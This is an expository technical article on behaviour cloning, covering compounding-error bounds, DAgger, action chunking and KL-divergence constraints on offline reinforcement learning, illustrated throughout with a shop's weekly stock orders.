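# Behaviour cloning as a constraint on learned policies, and where future inputs defeat it

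## What behaviour cloning is and why learned policies are held to it

Behaviour cloning teaches a program to make decisions by having it copy past ones. The program takes a log of past situations and what a person or an older program did in each, and fits a rule that makes the same choices in similar situations. Nobody has to specify the goal of the decisions, and the program does not have to experiment. Engineers have used the method since the late 1980s to steer vehicles, fly simulated aircraft and control robots.

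The copy can also be used to constrain other programs. Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a numerical reward, which sometimes produces behaviour that is both untried and undesirable. Developers therefore often fit a copy of past behaviour first, then penalise or block the reward-trained program when it strays too far from the copy. This works only in situations that the log covers. The program's own choices can lead to situations outside the log, and changes in the world can do so regardless of what the program does.

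### A shop and its weekly order

In an invented example, a shop manager orders stock once a week. The manager looks at the shelves and at recent demand, then places a small, medium or large order. What the manager sees is the *input*, called the *state* in the technical literature and written s. The order is the *action*, a. A *policy* is a rule, learned or not, that gives a probability to each action for each input, written π(a | s). The *behaviour policy*, β, is the policy that produced the records, here the habits of the shop's past managers. In ordinary weeks they ordered small with probability 0.6, medium with probability 0.3 and large with probability 0.1.

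The *reward* is the number that the owner wants to be high, here the week's profit. An order also changes what is on the shelves the week after, so one week's profit is not enough to judge it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the objective as the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The *value estimate* Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a at input s and following the policy from then on. The shop's Q covers only one week and is a model's estimate of that week's profit, in thousands, which is 1.0 for a small order, 1.5 for a medium one and 3.0 for a large one.

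Stock and demand are both part of the input, but they have different causes. Next week's stock is this week's stock plus the order minus the sales, so it depends on past orders. Orders don't affect demand, because customers have their own reasons for coming or not. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar problem for students, about a shop that can hold five widgets, can order none, two or four a day, and has three years of records. There too, the order adds to the stock, and demand is a random draw that the order cannot influence. The students may assume that the distribution of demand stays the same from day to day, which is not guaranteed in an actual shop.

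### Fitting the copy

Suppose the log holds N pairs of input and action. Behaviour cloning searches some family of policies, such as the neural networks of a given size, for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability:

maximise over π: (1/N) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. If the managers placed 60 small orders, 30 medium ones and 10 large ones in 100 ordinary weeks, a policy that gives each size a probability of one third scores ln(1/3), or −1.10. The policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.90, the highest possible score. A policy that never places large orders scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to an order size that occurred ten times. The highest-scoring policy in the search is the *clone*. It estimates the behaviour policy and may be inaccurate. With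 so few large orders in the log, their estimated probability could easily have been 0.07 or 0.13 instead of 0.1.

Gammelli and colleagues describe behaviour cloning in four steps: collect the demonstrations, choose the form of the policy, choose a loss that measures the mismatch between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, and minimise that loss. When the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, squared error is a common loss.

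The gap of 0.20 between the two scores above is an instance of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions (Q here is a distribution, not the value estimate) it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The natural logarithm gives the divergence in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With the managers' habits as P and the even split as Q, the three terms are 0.353, −0.032 and −0.120, which add up to 0.201 nats. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.241, so the order matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) presents behaviour cloning as finding the policy that minimises the KL divergence from the expert's policy to the learned one, averaged over the inputs that the expert meets. This is equivalent to maximum likelihood, because the part of the sum that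 contains only the expert's own probabilities is constant and the rest is the average log-probability with its sign reversed.

### Where the method comes from

The name "behaviour cloning" comes from research on human skill. People who are good at balancing, steering or flying usually cannot explain how they do it. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, called such skills tacit and argued that a learning program could extract them, given enough samples of what an expert saw and did. They called the resulting programs "clones". Researchers tested the method first on pole-balancing and then on flight simulators.

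The flight experiment comes from *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992). *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how it worked. Three people each flew a simulated plane thirty times through the same flight plan, from take-off through two turns to a landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control events. People react to what they saw a second or more earlier, so the logging program paired each action with a slightly older state of the simulation. A decision-tree program then turned the log into rules, with separate trees for the elevator, the rollers, the thrust and the flaps in each of seven stages of the flight. The researchers made one clone per pilot because pilots achieve the same result in different ways. One holds altitude with the throttle, another with constant small corrections to the elevator.

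The clones followed the flight plan, and flew more smoothly than one would expect from the logs, apparently because the tree-building program pruned away the pilots' lapses and hasty corrections. But Bain and Sammut write that in a situation outside the range of the training data, "the clone can fail entirely". They attribute this to the form of the rules, which link situations directly to actions and don't represent what an action is supposed to achieve.

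Driving researchers encountered the same problem at about the same time. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s, learned to keep a van on the road from examples of human steering. Its developers noticed that a competent driver rarely strays from the path and so provides almost no examples of returning to it. A clone that drifts slightly therefore encounters inputs it wasn't trained on and tends to make further errors.

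### From finished product to reference

In the flying and driving projects, the researchers trained a clone and used it as the final controller. That is reasonable when the records come from somebody worth copying. Murphy notes that plain behaviour cloning assumes they do, and Gammelli and colleagues list its dependence on demonstration quality among its limits.

On the model's figures, a clone of the past managers earns 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.35 thousand in an average week, while a policy that always orders large earns 3.0 thousand. The shop's owner may want to try to earn the difference using only the existing records, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Unlike cloning, it can make use of records left by mediocre decision-makers, because the rewards show which of their decisions turned out well.

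The clone also serves as the *reference policy*, the standard against which developers measure the reward-seeking policy. A *behaviour constraint* is a penalty or limit on the distance between the two. Murphy describes a recent family of methods that fit a clone and a value estimate to the same records, then adjust the policy towards actions that have a high estimated value and are also likely under the clone. A policy that always orders large departs from the clone by ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, and a constraint either forbids or penalises a departure of that size. *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (Morales and Sammut, 2004) had earlier combined imitation and reward for the flying task.

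### Why not simply take the highest estimate?

An owner who trusts the estimated profit of 3.0 does not need a constraint. An owner might distrust it because the estimate may be inaccurate, or because profit may be the wrong thing to measure.

The log records only the results of orders that managers placed. Suppose the model can also score a double order, twice the size of any in the log. Profit rises with order size in the log, so the model may well extrapolate to a figure above 3.0, and there is no record of an overflowing stockroom to correct it. A policy that picks the highest number then picks the double order. Levine and colleagues stress this interaction between the model's errors and the policy's choices. A learned value estimate will be too high for some unfamiliar actions and too low for others, but the policy picks actions with high estimates, so it ends up choosing actions whose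 values are overestimated.

When decisions have consequences beyond one week, the error also spreads. The usual training procedure fits Q(s, a) to a target, the observed reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next input and next action. The next input comes from the records, but the policy being trained chooses the next action, which may be one that no manager took at that input. An inflated value for next week's double order raises the target for this week's order, and another round of training passes the inflation back to the week before. A program that learns by acting would place the double order, lose money and revise its estimate, but an offline learner gets no such correction. Levine and colleagues warn that the errors can build up over rounds of training until the final policy is arbitrarily bad.

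How often this happens depends on the records. The same paper reports that ordinary value-based methods work reasonably well on some types of dataset. Its example is QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts by robots, although further practice on the robots still improved it considerably. Some methods address the problem without a behaviour constraint. They estimate how uncertain each value is and lower the uncertain ones, so the policy can depart from past behaviour where the evidence is good.

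The other reason for distrust is that the reward itself may be flawed, which would matter even if every estimate were exact. Somebody has to write the reward formula, and it is usually a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Gammelli and colleagues observe that a good reward is hard to write and that optimisation can exploit a flawed one in undesirable ways. Their widget shop example shows how easily a formula can leave something out. Its profit formula adds up the sales and subtracts rent, storage and the cost of the order. It has no term for whether a customer who finds the shelf empty comes back, so turning her away lowers the calculated profit by only one sale.

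Past behaviour may reflect knowledge that the formula lacks. A manager who remembers the month when a run of large orders left no cash for wages will order small, and the log records this habit, although the weekly profit figure leaves out the reason for it. A policy that stays near the managers' choices keeps some of that knowledge without anyone having to spell it out. But the log also records small orders made out of mere timidity, and nothing in it distinguishes them from the prudent ones. Levine and colleagues point out that the behaviour policy, and any policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy that the same records could support.

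More data helps with only one of these two reasons. A few hundred more large orders would either confirm the figure of 3.0 or lower it. But if weekly profit leaves out something the owner cares about, those extra orders would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Two ways for the inputs to change

So far, we have assumed that the policy will receive inputs like those in the log. This assumption fails under *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the logged inputs and those the policy receives in use.

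*Self-induced shift* is a change in a policy's inputs caused by its own actions. A policy that places large orders every week will soon face fuller shelves than the managers usually did.

*External shift* is a change in the inputs that the policy's actions do not cause and cannot prevent. For example, demand at a shop jumps when a rival across the street closes, regardless of what the shop ordered last week.

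The early clones were vulnerable to both. ALVINN's own actions took it off the path, and Bain and Sammut note that a clone might not withstand changed starting conditions or disturbances in the environment. A behaviour constraint mainly limits self-induced drift. Levine and colleagues point out that keeping a policy close to the behaviour policy also limits how far the inputs it visits can move, though the mathematical guarantee is loose. In the shop, orders close to the managers' habits keep stock close to levels the managers knew, provided demand behaves as it did before. The constraint acts only on orders, so it cannot keep demand within the range of the records.

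## Cloning past behaviour from records and checking where the copy fails

Before a clone can serve as a reference policy, someone has to fit it to the records and find where it fails. Tests on past records catch some faults but miss others, including the drift that follows from the copy's own mistakes, which is the fault researchers have studied most.

### Records, model and loss

The shop's log needs one row per week, containing the order and the stock and recent sales as the manager saw them when placing it. Timing matters because people react with a delay, which the flight researchers allowed for. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay on Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's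 action best, and the current image predicted it less well than any of the 17 images before it.

Before fitting anything, the shop sets aside part of the log for testing. It should set aside whole seasons rather than scattered weeks. Neighbouring weeks have similar stock and demand, so testing on a week whose neighbours are in the training data shows little about how the copy handles unfamiliar conditions.

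The model has to be flexible enough to express the manager's rule. Theorists call this assumption *realizability*, meaning that the family of policies the program searches contains the demonstrator's own policy. If a manager weighs stock, season and cash together, a model given only stock can't reproduce the rule, however long the log is. The loss can be the log-probability described earlier or, for quantities, squared error, but squared error causes a problem when different managers order in different ways.

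On held-out records, the share of weeks in which the copy and the manager choose the same order can understate how good the copy is, because the shop's managers vary in what they order. Even a perfect clone, drawing its orders with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would match the manager's order in only 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of weeks. Log-probability is a better measure here, since no policy beats the perfect clone's average of −0.90. In practice nobody knows that ceiling in advance, so the owner can only compare one model with another. When the demonstrator follows a fixed rule, with one choice for each input, the rate of disagreement is a meaningful measure, and most of the theory starts from it.

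### Why a good held-out score is not enough

All the held-out weeks come from a shop that the managers were running. Once the copy places the orders, one mistaken order can leave the shop with more stock than any manager ever let build up. Like ALVINN off its path, the copy then has no examples to follow and tends to make further mistakes. This is *compounding error*. A trial in which the copy only makes suggestions, while the manager still places the orders, does not expose it, because the stock still follows from the manager's orders. The copy has to run, in a simulator or in the shop. (Estimating its value from the records alone is possible but has difficulties of its own.)

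Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the manager follows a fixed rule. Let T be the number of weeks, or *horizon*, and let each week's loss range from 0 if all goes well to 1 if it goes as badly as possible. Let ε be the rate at which the copy disagrees with the manager, averaged over the weeks of a run in which the manager places the orders. A held-out test estimates ε.

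Take ε = 0.001 and T = 100. The copy then disagrees Tε = 0.1 times per run on average, so the chance that it disagrees at all is at most 0.1. If it never disagrees, it places exactly the manager's orders and has the manager's costs. If it does disagree, the worst outcome is that every week costs 1, which adds at most T = 100. Multiplying the chance by the damage gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε × T = J(π*) + T²ε

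where J(π) is the expected total cost of the copy and J(π*) that of the manager. The extra cost is at most 10 bad weeks. If each mistake spoiled only the week in which it happened, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1.

The expected cost can reach the limit of 10 when a single mistake can't be undone. Suppose cash is short in the first week, so the manager places a small order. If the copy places a large one, the payment bounces, the supplier closes the account and the shelves stay empty for all 100 weeks. Suppose the copy makes this mistake with probability 0.1 and agrees with the manager in every later week. Its average error rate is 0.1/100 = 0.001, so a held-out test shows 99.9% agreement, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the formula (1 − εT)J(π*) +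 T²ε for Ross and Bagnell's own example. The formula also gives 10 here if the manager's cost is zero.

If the copy has the same 0.001 chance of a fatal mistake every week, some mistakes come late and do less damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected loss in this case as a sum, in which the chance of a first error in week t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and the loss is the T − t + 1 weeks that remain. For these numbers the sum is about 4.9, which is half the worst case but still 49 times the loss when each mistake spoils only one week.

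The same quadratic growth appears in tasks with a discount factor γ and no fixed end, where the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, using an example with one starting state and two states that the system never leaves once it enters them.

Ross and Bagnell's example takes a copy with error rate ε as given, but Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that a copy fitted to even one recorded run would make no mistake there, because the run shows what the expert does at the point that matters. They therefore built harder problems, in which some inputs never appear in the records. They proved that for any learning method there is a problem on which the copy's extra cost is at least about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible inputs and N is the number of recorded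 runs. Knowing exactly how actions change the inputs reduces the growth from T² to at most T^1.5. The shop has only half of this knowledge, since it knows how orders change its stock but has to estimate demand.

### Asking the expert about the copy's own inputs

If the copy fails because it reaches inputs without examples, the direct remedy is to collect examples there. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to do this. The shop fits a first copy to the managers' log and lets it place the orders for a while. A manager then reviews the resulting weeks and writes down what he would have ordered in each. The shop adds these answers to the log, fits a new copy to the enlarged log, and repeats. In early rounds the manager may place some of the orders himself, so that fewer examples come from situations that a better copy would never reach. Ross and colleagues found, however,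 that the version without this help often worked best.

The guarantee changes because the developers now measure ε on inputs that the copy reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong order can add to the total cost if the manager takes over immediately afterwards. If the copy places the orders up to some week and the manager places the rest, postponing the handover by one week adds at most u times the chance of a wrong order in that week. Postponing it through all T weeks adds at most uTε. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger produces at least one policy whose error on its own inputs is close to the lowest that any single policy in the family could have achieved on all the data collected.

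How much this improves on plain cloning depends on u. If a surplus sells off within three weeks and costs no more than three bad weeks, u is 3 and the bound in the running example is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. In the trap, where the supplier has closed the account, even the manager can't restock the shelves, so u is about 100 and the bound returns to 10. Rajaraman and colleagues show more generally that being able to query the expert does not improve on plain cloning in the worst case.

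Ross and colleagues used DAgger for a kart-racing game, a Super Mario game and handwriting recognition, and report that it outperformed earlier approaches on the two games. The practical difficulty is the expert's time. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person labelling a robot's situations has to give fast control decisions without feeling their effects. A manager ordering stock has enough time to answer properly. But DAgger also requires a flawed copy to run the shop for a time. The new examples show the copy what to do in situations its own orders led to, but they cover only the demand that occurred in those weeks, so they don't prepare it for a later change in demand.

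### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

The T² bound encouraged a good deal of work on interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of the apparent advantage came from the way earlier researchers analysed cloning. For a demonstrator with a fixed rule, they prove that a copy fitted by log-probability falls short of the demonstrator by at most about

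R ln|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, |Π| the number of policies in the family and n the number of recorded runs. The horizon does not appear. With a million policies in the family, ln|Π| is about 14, and 1,000 runs bring the bound to 0.014R, apart from a constant factor, whether a run lasts ten weeks or a thousand.

The improvement comes from looking at whole runs. The older argument starts with an average error rate per week and treats each week's error as a separate chance of disaster. Foster and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the copy and the demonstrator give to an entire run. If each week can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss can still grow in proportion to T, but no faster. They tested the prediction by cloning trained experts on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that tasks of different lengths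 could be compared. The copies did no worse on longer tasks, and slightly better on the Atari game.

This result depends on several conditions. The family has to contain the demonstrator's policy, and the same rule has to apply at every step. If the copy needs a separate rule for every week, a factor of T comes back, as in the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. Quadratic growth can also return when demonstrators vary their choices, as the shop's managers do, and rewards accrue every week, unless single mistakes are recoverable. Because n counts independent runs, a shop with ten years of records has only five runs of about 100 weeks, each starting where the last one stopped.

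### Why continuous actions are different

These bounds count disagreements or compare probabilities, which makes sense for three order sizes. Suppose instead that the manager can order any quantity of rice and chooses 412.0 kilos, while the copy chooses 412.3. If small differences like this occur every week, a strict count marks the copy wrong every time, so ε is 1 and the T² bound is uninformative. The eventual error depends on whether small deviations fade or grow. If each step shrinks the existing deviation by a tenth and adds an error of 0.001, the deviation levels off at 0.01. If each step enlarges it by a tenth and adds the same error, it reaches about 138 after 100 steps.

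Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some problems, every smooth, deterministic copy makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's inputs by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This happens even though the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away if the controller does nothing.

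The copy's own corrections make its errors grow. As a rough analogy, suppose a copy managing a shop's stock responds to 10 surplus units by ordering 21 fewer than usual, leaving the shop 11 short. It then orders about 23 more than usual, which leaves a surplus of 12. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be distinguished well enough from the records. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both steady, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. Any simple copy that imitates the recorded actions closely will therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

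The result depends on the form of the policy, not the training method, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, the bounds hold even if the demonstrations are infinitely long. Simchowitz and colleagues find that policies that are not smooth, that use more than the current input, or that randomise differently at different inputs can avoid the problem in stable systems. So can records in which the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

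They also simulated one of their hard systems. A network trained by squared error drifted badly, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better. Doing nothing gave larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. They had designed the system to be difficult, so the result is little evidence of how often such systems occur in practice.

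### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out all or part of it before taking another observation. A shop that did this might decide four weeks of orders at a time. Developers agree that chunking improves cloned robot policies, but two recent papers give different reasons for the improvement.

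In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) use stability to explain why action chunking helps. A copy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its own deviations. With chunking, the copy carries out a sequence of actions without reacting, and if the sequence is long enough, a stable system damps the deviations in the meantime. They prove that this prevents the deviations from growing exponentially. For systems that are not stable by themselves, they recommend adding random noise to the actions while the expert acts as usual, so that the records show how the expert recovers. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

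To find out why chunking works, Lazzati and colleagues built delayed policies, which choose one action at a time but use an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90 these matched or beat chunking. Chunking's success there can't depend on producing a coherent sequence or on making fewer decisions, since delayed policies do neither. Part of the benefit comes from the lag in human behaviour, which a policy that sees only the current image can't reproduce. On some other tasks delay alone was not enough, and they attribute the rest of the benefit to what they call implicit ensembling. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages, which makes it resemble a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random was enough to match chunking in every setting they tried.

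The theorem and the experiments are compatible. Zhang and colleagues show that chunking is sufficient under certain conditions, even for an expert without any lag. Lazzati and colleagues agree that it reduces compounding error, but their experiments suggest that, on ordinary robot tasks with human demonstrators, stability is only part of why chunking helps and unbroken sequences are often unnecessary. A delayed policy is therefore a useful comparison for anyone considering chunking for another purpose. Chunking also has a drawback in a setting like the shop's. If the rival across the street closes just after the copy has settled four weeks of orders, the copy won't respond until the fifth week.

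### Averaging over different ways of acting

Compounding error can occur even when the log is good, but other faults come from what the log contains or leaves out. Suppose that at a certain stock level, one manager orders nothing and waits for the monthly delivery, while another orders 400 units at once. Both habits work, but a model that minimises squared error learns their average and orders 200, which may be too much for the first plan and too little for the second.

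Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, give the example of a junction where some drivers turn left and others right, so the average steering command matches neither turn. A network may also learn only one of the turns. On Claw, a test with several valid actions for the same observation, their combination of a diffusion policy and ordinary regression had 85% less error than squared-error cloning. Most of this reduction came from the diffusion part, since adding regression to a plain diffusion policy improved it by only about 10%. In simulated city driving without a fixed route, however, the plain diffusion policy could represent both turns but drove inconsistently.

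Squared error is a poor test for this fault because averaging the recorded actions minimises it. Plotting the copy's actions beside the recorded ones for similar inputs is more informative. If the log has orders at 0 and 400 and the copy's orders cluster near 200, the copy is averaging. When the log identifies who made each decision, fitting a separate copy to each demonstrator, as the flight researchers did, avoids much of the problem.

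### Copying the last action instead of reading the scene

Suppose the log includes last week's order among the inputs, and the managers changed their order size in only 5 weeks out of 100. A copy that always repeats last week's order matches their orders 95% of the time. It is wrong in exactly the 5 weeks when the managers decided a change was needed, and if it ever places too large an order by mistake, it will keep repeating that order.

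Spencer and colleagues describe the same fault in self-driving cars. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a cloned driver learns to brake if it has just braked, and one mistaken touch of the brake can bring it to a halt. They blame limited data or a limited model, which leaves the copy relying on an input that predicts the driver's actions well in the log but changes as soon as the copy acts. Other researchers had explained the fault as the learner mistaking the cause of the driver's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree because, in the experiments they examined, the model's inputs included everything relevant, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough varied data would have learned the right rule.

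Behaviour cloning problems can be divided into three regimes, according to whether the family of policies contains the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrator visited the inputs that the copy will reach. C is the largest ratio, over all inputs, of how often the copy meets an input to how often the demonstrator met it.

| Regime | Family contains the demonstrator's policy | Demonstrator visited the copy's inputs | Extra cost of plain cloning | Remedy |
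|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes | Close to zero with enough data | More data and a flexible model |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if sometimes rarely (C is finite) | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Old records and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them (C is infinite) | Up to T²ε | New answers from the demonstrator |

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, the Goldilocks bound is 0.5, between 0.1 for isolated mistakes and 10 for the trap. Spencer and colleagues' method for this regime, ALICE, runs the copy in a simulator to see which inputs it reaches. One version then refits the copy with more weight on those inputs in the old records. If the copy meets overfull shelves five times as often as the managers did, each recorded week with overfull shelves counts five times. Reweighting can't help with a kind of week that is missing from the records.

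Spencer and colleagues also found that popular benchmarks for imitation learning fall in the easy regime, where plain cloning does very well, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that cloning will work for a shop or a car in a harder regime. A copy that repeats past actions typically scores much better on held-out records than in a live run. The owner can look for this problem earlier by separately scoring the weeks in which the manager changed the order, where a copy that always repeats last week's order gets 0% instead of 95%. The owner can also fit a second copy without last week's order as an input and run both. The second copy may run the shop better even if its held-out score is lower.

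*MOON* (2026) applies an unusually direct version of this check to four programs that follow written directions through simulated buildings, using past camera images as well as the current one. When each program strayed more than two metres from its route, the researchers ran it once with its stored history and once with the history erased. Erasing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% in these cases, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% when the programs were on the correct route.

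After a wrong turn, the programs kept going without turning in 48% of cases when they had their history and in 11% when it was erased. An expert at the same spot would have done so in 2%. Replacing the history with images from a different building left most of the harm in place, which suggests that having a long history matters more than what it shows. Even with the history erased, most runs that left the route failed. The results show that an input can be useful in ordinary conditions and harmful after a mistake, which an average over held-out records would hide.

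### Acting on information that the copy does not have

Some decisions depend on information that was never logged. Suppose a friend at the town hall phones the managers when a festival is coming, which happens in 10 weeks out of 100. The managers place large orders in exactly those weeks, and nobody records the calls. The copy learns to place a large order with probability 0.1 each week. Over 100 weeks it places about 10 large orders, but on average nine of them fall in ordinary weeks and only one in a festival week, so the shop is understocked for the other nine festivals.

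In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argues more generally that a copy without the demonstrator's information still reproduces the demonstrator's actions in the right proportions. In effect, it guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as somebody who had observed it. It doesn't ask more questions to compensate, because a manager who already knows about the festival has no reason to phone anyone, and so the log contains few enquiries to copy. Gao worries that this happens silently. He considers it one source of the invented facts in the output of language models, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 as his examples, but he supports this with an argument, not an experiment.

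The copy can also go wrong when it has information that the manager lacked. It will make enquiries it doesn't need and then act as though it knew no more than the manager. A difference in ability can cause the same mismatch even when both have the same information. For example, a program that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely.

Ordinary tests do little to reveal a missing input. The copy's order sizes have the right frequencies, and its held-out log-probability of −0.90 is the best possible with the recorded inputs. The gap appears only when somebody adds the festival calendar to the log. The best possible score then rises to about −0.57, if small and medium orders are still in a two-to-one ratio in other weeks. So it is worth asking the managers what they look at before ordering and refitting the copy with whatever they mention. In a live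 run, the owner can check whether the bad weeks share something that the log doesn't record.

Incomplete information does the most damage when conditions also change. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies experts who respond to a hidden condition, such as the severity of an illness, when the copy has only a noisy measurement of it. Cloning from the measurement is reasonable as long as its relation to the hidden condition stays the same. If a hospital with differently calibrated devices adopts the policy, the copy is systematically wrong, and more records from the first hospital don't remove the error. In the shop, a new till that counts deliveries before they reach the shelves would have the same effect. Held-out records from the old till can't reveal the problem, but a few weeks of records from the new till, or from another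 branch that already uses it, could.

Bo and Ghassami propose estimating what the expert would do at a given visible input, averaged over the hidden conditions. A change in the measuring device does not affect this target. On partly simulated patient data, their method withstood shifts better than cloning did. The target still depends on how common each hidden condition is, so it would change if severe cases became more common.

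Gao considers training with a reward as another remedy, since false confidence lowers the reward a policy receives, but notes that this reintroduces the risk of exploiting a flawed reward function. Keeping the policy close to the clone limits that risk but also makes false confidence harder to correct. Gao points out that the usual KL penalty applies to corrections of false confidence as much as to any other change.

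## Choosing what the constraint compares

To keep a reward-seeking policy close to a clone, the shop's owner has to decide what counts as a departure. The owner could compare the policy's order probabilities with the clone's, check only whether a manager has ever placed such an order, or ignore the order and look at the stock it leads to. The forms below run roughly from tightest to loosest. The clone still gives small, medium and large orders probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their estimated values are 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 thousand. The value model estimates 6.0 thousand for the double order, which no manager ever placed.

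### Copying the better decisions more often

The tightest form is close to plain behaviour cloning. The shop fits a policy to the same log but gives more weight to the weeks with better orders:

maximise over π: (1/N) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cloning. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to set the weights. One method copies only the actions that a learned value function scores highly, and another trains a classifier to score how expert-like each recorded action is. A common choice is w = exp(A/λ), where A is the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the policy's average value at that input. If the weights used Q instead, a poor order just before Christmas could outweigh a good one in February, because every order earns more in December.

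At any input, the best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to β(a | s) × w(s, a), as if a week with weight 20 had occurred twenty times. The log contains no double orders to copy, so the estimate of 6.0 has no effect on the policy.

The same idea can protect the value estimates. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) explains that some methods compute their training targets only from actions in the log, so they never evaluate the value model on unfamiliar ones. These methods can't find an action better than those in the log, which is a serious limit when good actions are rare there.

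### Penalising divergence from the clone

The most common constraint penalises the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the clone's:

maximise over π: E[Q(s, a)] − λ KL(π ‖ β)

Here KL(π ‖ β) is the divergence D(π ‖ β) defined earlier, and β stands for the clone. The optimum has a simple formula. Fix one input, leave s out of the notation, and define

π*(a) = β(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ β(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

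Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ ln [π*(a)/β(a)] + λ ln Z for every action that the clone takes. Substituting this for Q in the objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy doesn't affect λ ln Z, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π*, where π*(a | s) is proportional to β(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

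With λ = 1, the shop's policy places small, medium and large orders with probabilities 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, and scores 1.61 on the penalised objective. The clone incurs no penalty and scores 1.35. A policy that always orders large scores 3.0 − 2.30 = 0.70.

Weighted copying with weights exp(Q/λ) also produces this policy, but during training it needs values only for logged actions. Directly optimising the penalised objective requires the value model to evaluate whatever actions the policy tries.

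The formula also shows that if β gives the double order zero probability, π does too, because zero times exp(Q/λ) is zero whatever the estimate Q. Any policy that places double orders would then incur an infinite penalty.

This protection requires the clone to assign a probability of exactly zero, which a fitted clone rarely does. Suppose the managers never place a double order but the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. Since exp(6) is about 403, the optimal policy at λ = 1 places a double order in 7.5% of weeks. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one diverges greatly from the other. Here, the managers' divergence from the clone is 0.001 nats, and a policy identical to the clone incurs no penalty. Yet that policy's divergence from the managers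 is infinite, because it sometimes places a double order and they never do.

A developer must also decide where to put the penalty. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes a penalty on the policy alone from one inside the value function. In the shop, a penalty on the policy alone makes this week's order resemble the managers' orders. A penalty inside the value function also lowers the value of an order if it leads to later weeks in which the policy would depart from the managers' orders.

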